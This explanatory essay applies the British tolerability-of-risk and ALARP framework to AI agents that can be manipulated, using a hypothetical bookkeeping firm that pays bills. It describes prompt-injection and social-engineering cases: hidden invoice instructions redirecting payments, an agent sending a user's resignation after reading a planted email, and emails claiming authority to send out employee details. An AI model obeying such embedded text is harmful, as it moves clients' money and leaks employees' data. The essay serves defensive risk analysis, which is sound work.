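# Setting tolerable residual risk for AI agents that can be manipulated

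## What the deployer must decide and why some risk remains

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may read and do. Agents are useful largely because they read text that other people have written, but some of those people want to use the agent for their own purposes. Manipulation means using what an agent reads or is told to make it act against the interests or instructions of those it serves. Deployers can choose from many measures against manipulation, and residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place.

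For a general-purpose agent the residual risk is never zero, so the deployer has to decide whether to accept it. British safety regulators have long faced similar decisions, and they sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. However, they developed their methods for accidents, whereas a manipulated agent fails because someone deliberately made it fail.

Tools also make an agent's mistakes more serious. As Syed, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same error may be hard to reverse when an agent acts on it in a financial account. Suppose a bookkeeping firm wants an agent to read suppliers' email and pay bills from its clients' accounts. The firm would be the deployer, but the money at risk would belong to its clients.

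### Hidden instructions, jailbreaks and lies

Indirect prompt injection is manipulation by instructions hidden in material the agent reads. An attacker might add white text on a white background to an invoice, telling the agent to send the next payment to a new account. The firm's staff would not see the text, and the attacker would not need to break into the firm's systems. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

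In jailbreaking, a user with legitimate access persuades the model to break rules set by its maker or deployer, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. At the bookkeeping firm, an employee might persuade the agent to break a payment rule. The firm knows who its employees are and can discipline them, but it has no such control over outsiders who write to its inbox.

An attacker can also lie to the agent. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two messages from an imaginary seller of airline tickets, both quoting a price of £100. One also tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, an order that a filter could in principle spot. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. It contains no order, and it is an attack only if the seller does not mean to pay. Defences that search for hidden commands therefore do not help.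 The 2025 models that Schlichtkrull tested without protection passed on between 62% and 98% of the misleading documents. The bookkeeping firm faces an old version of this attack, in which an email in a supplier's name announces a change of bank account.

Looking up the supplier may not be enough either. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes attackers who tamper with the search and database results an agent receives, which agents tend to trust.

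### One stream of tokens

The part of an agent that reads and decides is a large language model. It predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. When the firm's agent opens an email, the software joins the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of the email into a single sequence. The model then predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

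Security engineers have faced a similar problem with databases, which attackers have broken into for nearly thirty years by typing commands into web forms. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a command in the database language SQL, it may run whatever the visitor typed. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command beforehand with a slot for the surname, and the database engine treats anything in the slot as data.

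In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour its deployer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Attackers had already used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

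David C instead compared a language model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the people who own the risk can make an attack less likely or less damaging but cannot fix the flaw. The conclusion is that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

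This is an argument from how models work, and David C hedged it, giving "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, went further and offered a proof. They imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate the observer can reach is

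P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical representations to 1 when their representations never overlap. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap. At the model's input there always is some, because a word such as "you" or "write" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. The untrusted text then enters the same calculation that decides whether to use a tool. Finite training cannot check the model against every way of encoding a message, and so, Pant and colleagues conclude, nothing inside that shared calculation can guarantee that a mere change of encoding will never change what the agent does.

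The proof is weaker for the model's deeper layers, where the surrounding words have altered each representation, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. Their theorem also rules out a guarantee without estimating how often attacks succeed. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a related limit for filters that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. A filter that treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe ones unchanged cannot make every output safe. This result does not cover systems that can reject a suspicious message outright.

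### How the two positions have moved

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same view as the NCSC. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection with scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one example, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained planted an email in a test user's inbox. When asked to draft an out-of-office reply, the Atlas browser agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI still expected quick cycles of attack and repair to keep reducing the risk. Because OpenAI sells agents, its admission that some risk will probably remain is more credible than its optimism about reducing it.

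By March 2026 OpenAI had changed its emphasis. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats the most effective attacks as social engineering, which exploits trust and authority. It describes an email, written as a follow-up to a meeting, which stated that the agent had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside address. Because detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, OpenAI recommended designs that limit the damage even when an attack succeeds.

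After explaining the flaw, the NCSC began advising on how far to trust an agent. In May 2026 it co-authored the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out the bookkeeping firm's agent before any analysis. But the document also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to go further. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC added interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, its main points are to work out how much autonomy the task needs, not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model, and to keep checking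 that the autonomy is proportionate to the organisation's risk tolerance. Neither body has withdrawn its statement of December 2025.

### What is irreducible

A deployer can use better models and filters to lower the chance that an attacker fools the agent's model, but cannot bring that chance to zero. The harm that follows is a separate matter and depends on what the agent is allowed to do. David C suggests assuming the worst case, which is the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

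The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a scenario similar to the bookkeeping firm's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. If the agent had been given narrower access, the attacker could have done much less with the same compromise.

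The impossibility proof also does not apply to controls outside the model. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which a separate mechanism, not directly controlled by the model, authorises the use of tools. If the firm's bank refuses any payment above a set limit, even an attacker who has completely fooled the agent cannot get a larger payment through. But the limit does not distinguish true invoices from false ones, so a fraudulent bill below it will still go through. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave this gap, just as a parameterised query stops a visitor from running commands but not from entering a false surname. Tight limits also reduce the benefit to the deployer, since an agent restricted enough to do no harm may not be able to do much useful work.

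### The case that the problem is nearly solved

Test results from 2026 have persuaded some people that this account is out of date. In July Anthropic reported that attacks on its Claude model Opus 5 had failed in all 129 of the company's browser test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the result as important, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a remark reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The optimists have a point, because a deployer can live without a guarantee if attacks succeed rarely enough and do little enough harm when they do, and the impossibility proofs do not contradict this.

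The bookkeeping firm can rely on Anthropic's figure of zero only if three conditions hold. First, the firm must run the same system with its two extra safeguards switched on, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder gives a rate of 3.7% without them. Second, the test attacks must be as varied as those in the firm's inbox, which is hard to achieve. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of test attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. Third, the system's resistance to hidden instructions must extend to plain fraud. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which gives agents 320 tasks drawn partly from documented fraud cases, suggests that the two are independent abilities, so a model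 may be strong in one and weak in the other.

The result would also have to hold up against new attacks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that same July. The article appeared five days before Cherny's remark, so it may reveal little about Opus 5, but it shows how fast new methods arrive. In June, Willison had described a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by email. Willison took this as a sign of real progress but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

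Whether prompt injection can be solved outright depends on model architecture. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, held that prevention is impossible in general but improving in specific cases. A reader replied that this limit may apply only to current designs, which process all input as one undifferentiated stream. The exceptions to Pant and colleagues' theorem support the reader's view, since the theorem does not cover models that encode trusted and untrusted text separately, or models whose structure blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions. A deployer who hears that a new model has ended prompt injection could reasonably ask whether it uses either design.

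### Deploy, restrict, delay or refuse

The bookkeeping firm can deploy the agent as proposed, deploy it with less authority, delay, or refuse. Deploying it as proposed is defensible only if the firm has looked at the worst a fooled agent could do with all its permissions and can justify exposing its clients to that. With less authority, the agent might read the email and prepare each payment, while a person releases it. The firm would keep much of the saving in labour, but the person releasing payments may stop reading them.

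Delaying deployment makes sense when the firm can name what it is waiting for, such as a test of the agent on the firm's own kind of correspondence or a new control at the bank. As a minimum standard, the NCSC said in a May 2026 blog post, reprinted by New Business, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC also asked whether the task needs AI at all. If suppliers entered their bills through a structured form, ordinary software could process most of them without reading free text from strangers, and the firm would not lose much by refusing the agent. In the same post, the NCSC held people accountable for the decision to deploy and for the access they grant, so the firm cannot blame the agent.

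Refusing or delaying deployment usually leaves a human clerk paying the bills, and criminals deceive clerks too. In a Hong Kong fraud in January 2024, the attackers staged a video conference using pre-recorded deepfakes. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) attributes the loss to a decision process that failed under apparent authority and too little time to verify, rather than to ignorance of such frauds. The deployer therefore needs to compare the agent's residual risk with the clerk's.

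Clerks have defences that models lack. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan list instinct, the trust people build through repeated dealings, and workplace procedures for approval and escalation. They add an "interruption reflex", the habit of stopping when something feels off. A clerk who doubts an invoice asks the boss, whereas a model tends to decide on its own. They also judged models far more gullible than people, but they wrote in January 2026, before that summer's results, and argued from examples without measuring the gullibility of either.

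Scale is a more lasting difference between the agent and a clerk. An attacker can practise repeatedly in private on a copy of the same model, then send the message that worked to every firm using that model in a similar way. Nobody can practise like that on a particular clerk, and a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next. However, a clerk gets tired at the end of the month and may defer to an impatient director. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and then building those. Many firms would require a clerk to call a number already on file before changing a supplier's bank details in response to an email. The bookkeeping firm should compare a clerk and an agent working under that same rule, because dropping it for the agent would add a risk unrelated to language models.

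## How the tolerability of risk framework works

The bookkeeping firm can learn which is riskier by comparing the agent with a clerk, but not whether either is safe enough. To decide what is safe enough, British safety regulators set an upper limit on the risk that anyone should have to bear, and they expect whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The duty to keep reducing risk is the older of these two ideas and began in coal mining.

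### From a coal mine to a nuclear inquiry

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road along which miners travelled. Owners who failed to do so were liable unless they could prove that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the leading case by the legal charity CASCAIDr. The widow of a miner who died when the side of a road fell in sued the National Coal Board, which then ran Britain's mines, and in 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

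Lord Justice Asquith's test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* is still the usual starting point. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act requires every employer in Great Britain to protect its employees, and anyone else its work may endanger, so far as is reasonably practicable. Breach of this duty is a crime, and under section 40 the accused must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Engineers usually speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety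 regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

Asquith's test sets no upper limit on risk, so an employer who had taken every reasonable measure could pass it and still expose people to great danger. This mattered more once the danger came from nuclear reactors, because the people living near them had not chosen to take the risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and close examination at a second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point.

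HSE chose the word "tolerable" because tolerating a risk differs from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect that person to keep reviewing and reducing it, whereas people who accept a risk are content to leave it more or less as it is. HSE rejected the view, held by many experts at the time, that the public could not grasp such risks or did not want to hear about them. It held that experts alone should not decide what is tolerable, because other people have to bear the risk. This principle is awkward for the bookkeeping firm, whose clients would bear most of the losses from a manipulated agent while the firm kept most of the savings.

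### Three regions and their limits

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the method from nuclear power to every risk under the 1974 Act. It combined three principles that other regulators have often used alone. Some regulators cap the risk that any person may face, which protects everyone equally but can lead to planning for far-fetched worst cases. Others compare the cost of each measure with the harm it prevents, which avoids wasting effort on such cases but sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Still others require state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances, so a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one producing medicines. HSE caps the risk, weighs costs against benefits below the cap, and expects sound technical practice at every level of risk.

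For the risk of death, HSE draws the boundaries as follows. The figures are yearly chances for one exposed person.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable (HSE also says "unacceptable") | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million | The activity may go on if the risk is ALARP and under regular review |
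| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more |

The limit for workers is roughly the risk that the most exposed groups faced in dangerous industries such as mining. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them. One in a million is tiny compared with an average person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, about 1 in 100. HSE usually works out the risk for a hypothetical person, such as an employee who does the job for forty hours a week, so an employer cannot lower the figure by replacing its staff every few months.

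HSE itself says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the workers' limit. Public concern can also lead to tighter control even where the risk of death is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing providers of adventure activities, although deaths had been rare.

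HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from the case of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there barely tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

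Limits on individual risk are not enough, because a risk that is small for each person can still kill many people at once. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills exactly 50 people. On average, it kills 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01 people a year. If 10,000 neighbours share the risk equally, each faces a yearly chance of death of 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Each neighbour's risk is at the edge of broadly acceptable, yet the plant as a whole is at the limit of what HSE will tolerate. Manipulation of an AI agent can also harm many people at once, because a message that works on one client's account may work on all of them the same night.

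An activity can also be intolerable because nobody can find a control they trust to work in practice. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because it turns from solid to vapour so readily that workers' exposure is very hard to control. An agent with unlimited access to clients' accounts is in a similar position, though a payment limit at the bank may move it out of the intolerable region.

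HSE has proposed numerical limits only for death, but the three regions can be used with other measures. For some harmful chemicals with no known safe level, the 2001 document describes a maximum concentration in the air that marked the edge of the intolerable region, and employers had to stay as far below it as was reasonably practicable. The bookkeeping firm could similarly set its limits in pounds, but it would have more trouble estimating how often losses would occur. HSE could check its figures against decades of accident records, whereas an attacker who finds a new trick can make the firm's past records useless for predicting losses.

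### What the ALARP duty requires

Most risks lie below the upper limit, so the ALARP duty usually determines what an organisation has to do. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the licensing of nuclear sites from HSE, explains the duty in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors reissued in October 2025. In essence, the duty-holder, which is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, has to say what more could be done to reduce the risk and why it is not being done.

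HSE therefore presumes that the duty-holder will adopt a further measure unless the duty-holder shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, so an inspector does not have to prove that the measure is worth its cost. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE concedes that many real decisions fall between these extremes and that there is no simple formula for making them.

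Whether the duty-holder can afford the measure is irrelevant. HSE's reason is fairness between competitors, since a struggling company could otherwise lawfully run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. ONR adds one qualification, that difficulty in finding the means can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" a measure involves. Under this rule, a bookkeeping firm with five staff would have to protect its clients as well as a large accountancy practice does, or do without the agent if it could not pay for the controls.

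The duty applies before anyone is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over bacteria in a cooling system, although the prosecution had not shown that any passer-by had inhaled them. Possible danger to the public was enough. The danger must also be reasonably foreseeable and within the duty-holder's power to reduce. ONR includes dangers from outside the organisation, so a duty-holder is not excused simply because an attacker caused the danger. After the warnings from the NCSC and OpenAI, a deployer could not easily claim that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

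A risk that is ALARP can still cause harm. HSE tells its inspectors to expect accidents even where the duty-holder has done everything the law requires, because only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely. Similarly, a fraud that gets past a well-protected agent does not by itself prove that the firm broke its duty, though it is a strong reason to check whether the firm judged the risk correctly.

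The 1974 Act covers health and safety, not financial loss, so the bookkeeping firm would be adopting this standard by choice. HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions as a regulator. It welcomed others using the same approach, provided they allowed for differences in context. For example, HSE is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas the firm would be judging a risk from which it profits.

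### Passing one test and failing the other

ONR's guide treats whether a risk is tolerable and whether it is ALARP as separate questions. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the 2001 document lists ALARP among the conditions on which people tolerate a risk. The legal duty to reduce a risk applies whatever its size, and the regulator uses the three regions mainly to decide how much attention to give it. A duty-holder can therefore meet the duty in full and still be left with an unacceptable risk, or have a broadly acceptable risk without having met the duty.

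Suppose the bookkeeping firm has adopted every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, but a single deceptive email could still empty a client's account. The risk is then ALARP, but if the client could not survive the loss, it is also intolerable, and the firm's efforts to reduce it do not justify going ahead. ONR likewise expects operators of ageing nuclear plants to shut them down if the risk is intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative.

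Now suppose the agent can pay only small bills to suppliers already on file, so likely losses are trivial. The bank offers a free alert for unusual payments, but nobody at the firm has switched it on. No regulator would spend much time on a risk this small, but it is still not ALARP, because the firm could reduce it at almost no cost and has no reason not to.

ONR applies both tests through nine numerical targets, each with an upper level and a lower objective. It generally expects a new facility to be below the upper level as a minimum, and then asks what else the operator considered. A deployer who reports only that losses are within the agreed limit has addressed only one of the two tests.

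### Relevant good practice

Few duty-holders weigh risk against sacrifice from scratch. In the great majority of cases, HSE compares what they do with relevant good practice, which means measures it accepts as satisfying the law when applied properly in similar circumstances. HSE settles on these measures through discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and others. It assumes that the people who settled on a practice balanced risk and sacrifice correctly at the time, and that the practice is still up to date.

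Good practice means practice that is good enough, not necessarily the best. If a few companies exceed the standard because they want to lead their industry or have made an agreement with their staff, inspectors should not force the rest to follow. The practice must also suit the case. ONR gives most weight to codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved, then to regulators' published guidance, then to standards and guidance from other bodies, and least to unwritten custom. Only the approved codes have special legal status. A duty-holder may do something else if it controls the risk at least as well.

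People can follow good practice without estimating probabilities. A machine that needs a guard needs it however briefly anyone uses the machine. This appeals to a deployer facing attackers, because the rule about calling suppliers before changing their bank details is useful whether fraud is common or rare.

The method works less well with new technology. If no relevant good practice exists, HSE expects duty-holders to follow the nearest practice as far as it applies, then look for further measures and compare the risk with the sacrifice directly. If the consequences could be severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* adds that good practice alone may not be enough when one event could harm many people and the circumstances are partly outside the practice's scope. An agent that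 reads strangers' email and moves other people's money fits this description fairly well. Existing payment controls are relevant, but their designers assumed a person would read the invoices.

### How other legal standards differ

American negligence law has a famous test that looks similar. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if

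B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that an extra payment check would cost the bookkeeping firm £8,000 a year and save clients an average of £5,000. Under the Hand formula the firm could leave it out. Under ALARP it would have to show that £8,000 is grossly disproportionate to £5,000, which would be hard. How far cost must exceed benefit depends partly on the size of the risk.

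The two tests also differ in timing and burden of proof. An American claimant normally has to suffer harm first and then prove that the defendant was careless. The British duty applies before any harm occurs, and the employer has to justify leaving out a measure.

Dutch law relies more on fixed numbers. Near plants that handle dangerous substances, it sets a maximum yearly risk of death of one in a million for anyone living in a house. HSE uses the same figure to mark the point below which it usually stops pressing for improvement. For accidents with many deaths, Dutch authorities long used a guideline of

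F = 10⁻³ ÷ N²

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. With N at 50, the formula gives 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's 1 in 5,000. The gap is smaller in practice than it looks. HSE's figure is an outer limit, and the ALARP duty pushes most sites well below it. On new housing near chemical plants the two countries are also closer, because HSE advises against most developments where the yearly risk is above 10 in a million and raises no safety objection below 1 in a million.

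A fixed limit is easy to understand and gives everyone the same protection, but a company that has met it has little legal reason to go further. It is also only as reliable as the frequency estimate behind it. The bookkeeping firm would therefore be better served by a cap on the size of a loss, which a bank can enforce, than by a cap on how often attacks succeed.

Other rules give less weight to cost than ALARP does. European law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without upsetting the balance between the device's benefits and its risks. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Under such a standard, the bookkeeping firm would have to add every filter, check and human approval that worked, whatever the cost, until the agent was no longer useful. The firm would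 not have to weigh safeguards against their cost, but it would still have to decide how much usefulness to give up.

In Case C-127/05, the European Commission tried to show that the British approach was unlawful. A 1989 directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and lets governments relax that responsibility only for abnormal or exceptional events. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" also let British employers avoid responsibility by showing that a measure cost too much. The United Kingdom replied that the duty was already strict and backed by criminal penalties, and that the defence was narrow.

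The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive does not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the directive. The ruling rejected the claim that European law forbade ALARP, but it is a limited endorsement, because the Commission lost for lack of proof and the court did not find that gross disproportion was the right test.

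### The price of a life

When HSE formally compares costs and benefits, it needs a figure for the benefit of preventing a death. In 2001 it used about £1 million. This figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million and could expect one fewer death among them. Many people feel that weighing deaths against money is wrong in itself. HSE replies that the figure is neither the value of anyone's life nor the compensation due for losing it.

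The reply answers part of the objection. Any organisation that limits its spending on safety has put some price on it, and stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. HSE also treats the calculation as one consideration among several, and the upper limit on risk applies however large the benefits are. But the argument works best when the people who pay for safety are also the people at risk, and is less persuasive when a company saves the money and someone else bears the risk. The harms in the bookkeeping firm's case are mostly financial and so easier to price, but a loss that a large client would barely notice could leave a small one unable to pay its staff.

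### Vagueness and the current reforms

Industry's main complaint is that companies cannot tell when they have done enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the UK government set up to review nuclear regulation, found in its interim report that uncertainty about the words "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution and added cost and delay. The government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports that companies struggled to judge when "enough evidence is enough", and that some described decisions so cautious that they increased a different risk.

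Regulators reply that a flexible duty lets companies choose their own methods and does not need rewriting for each new technology. *Ways of Working* adds, as a rule of thumb, that less evidence is needed when a risk is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. ONR also points to its 2024 survey, in which 72% of stakeholders agreed that the regulator acts proportionately. The survey had only 150 responses and covered the regulator's conduct, so it is weak evidence that the legal test is clear.

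Some critics want to abolish the gross disproportion test. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's final report (Fingleton, 2025), recommended replacing it with a judgement of what is proportionate to the level of risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites a 2011 Supreme Court judgment that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. That was one judge's view, and HSE and ONR have continued to use the test. Nail's law firm had also lobbied the taskforce for almost exactly the change it recommended. Still, the critics have a point about the wording, since "gross disproportion" comes from Asquith and does not appear in the 1974 Act.

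The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but so far it has promised to define the test rather than drop it. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which it published in March, announced two measures for the nuclear industry: a legal definition of gross disproportion by the end of the year, and an expert panel to define "tolerable" and related terms by June. The same document illustrates the difficulty of the test by stating it backwards. It says employers must act unless the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost, but the test actually requires them to act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

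*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue. ONR has meanwhile published a policy confirming that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that no law prescribes. It has also consulted on new principles for assessing nuclear safety cases and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

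Less is changing outside the nuclear industry. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework to new web pages, but did not intend to change the framework's principles. A deployer can therefore still use the 2001 framework, but would be wise to record which version of the gross disproportion test it applied, because a definition written for nuclear operators may influence how others read the phrase.

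## Describing the harms and setting the limits

HSE sets its upper limits as yearly chances of death, but a manipulated bookkeeping agent would harm people through lost money, lost privacy or a disrupted service. The firm therefore has to write its own limits, and it first needs to know which harms they should cover.

### Listing the scenarios

A harm scenario is a short account of how a manipulated agent could hurt a particular person. To find the scenarios, the firm can list the sources the agent reads and who can write to them, the records and accounts it can reach, and the actions it can take. The firm then combines the lists. For every source an outsider can write to, the firm assumes the agent obeys whatever it finds there and works out what the outsider could gain from each action.

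Suppose that the firm has 400 clients (all figures for the firm here are assumptions). Its agent reads email from anyone who knows the address, has access to clients' bank accounts and payroll files, and can pay bills, send email and edit the list of suppliers. Because the agent reads outside email and pays bills, an attacker can use the familiar fraud of sending a false invoice. Because it can also read payroll files and send email, an attacker can trick it into leaking employees' pay and bank details. Its access to the list of suppliers allows a slower attack, in which an email in March gets the agent to change a supplier's account number, and the money goes to the attacker in April, when the agent pays a genuine bill.

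The list grows quickly as the firm connects more systems. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook warns in the 2026 column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that one wrong judgement can then spread from system to system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature because so much depends on the tools and context around a model. A deployer can anticipate misuse better than the model's developer in one respect, because the deployer knows which tools it has connected.

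### Grading each scenario

The firm can then grade each scenario by how large the loss would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how soon someone would notice it, and who would bear it.

| Scenario | Size | Reversible? | Who notices, and when | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false change of bank details sends a payment to a thief | £50,000 | Rarely, once the thief has moved the money | The real supplier, after about a month | The client |
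| The agent emails a payroll file to a stranger | Pay and bank details of 40 people | No | Perhaps nobody | The client's employees |
| A supplier pads a bill and the agent pays it | £300 | Usually | The firm, at the end of the month | The client, briefly |
| The agent corrupts a client's ledger | A week of staff time | Yes, from a backup | The firm, within days | The firm, and suppliers who are paid late |
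| One message works on many clients in a night | Up to £50,000 for each client | Rarely | The firm, the next morning | The clients, and the firm if it refunds them |

Detecting harm quickly matters mostly because it affects whether anyone can reverse it. A bank may be able to recover a payment if the firm reports it within the hour, but probably not if nobody notices until a supplier queries it a month later. Quick detection helps much less with the payroll file, because the stranger already has a copy.

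The last column separates the firm's own losses from other people's. The firm may risk its own fees and reputation, but its clients did not choose the agent, and their employees may not know that it exists. These outsiders are easy to miss. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineering body IEEE that requires developers to identify people affected indirectly as well as directly. For self-driving cars, the standard's list includes taxi unions and parking enforcers.

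Consent can justify different limits for the same harm. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance began letting customers connect AI agents to trade for them. *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the service had no built-in loss limit and that customers had to cap the risk themselves through separate subaccounts. A customer who puts $500 in a subaccount has at least chosen to risk $500. The bookkeeping firm's clients could make a similar choice if the firm explained the risk and offered a lower fee, but the clients' employees could not. For people who never agreed to the agent's use, the firm could set a limit ten times stricter, as HSE does for the public.

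### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance itself, after using one of the company's AI tools to help them break in. The attack began in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the company's investigation. An engineer on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, adds that the engineer was trying to install an AI coding assistant. Binance replaced the engineer's computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who else worked on the wallets.

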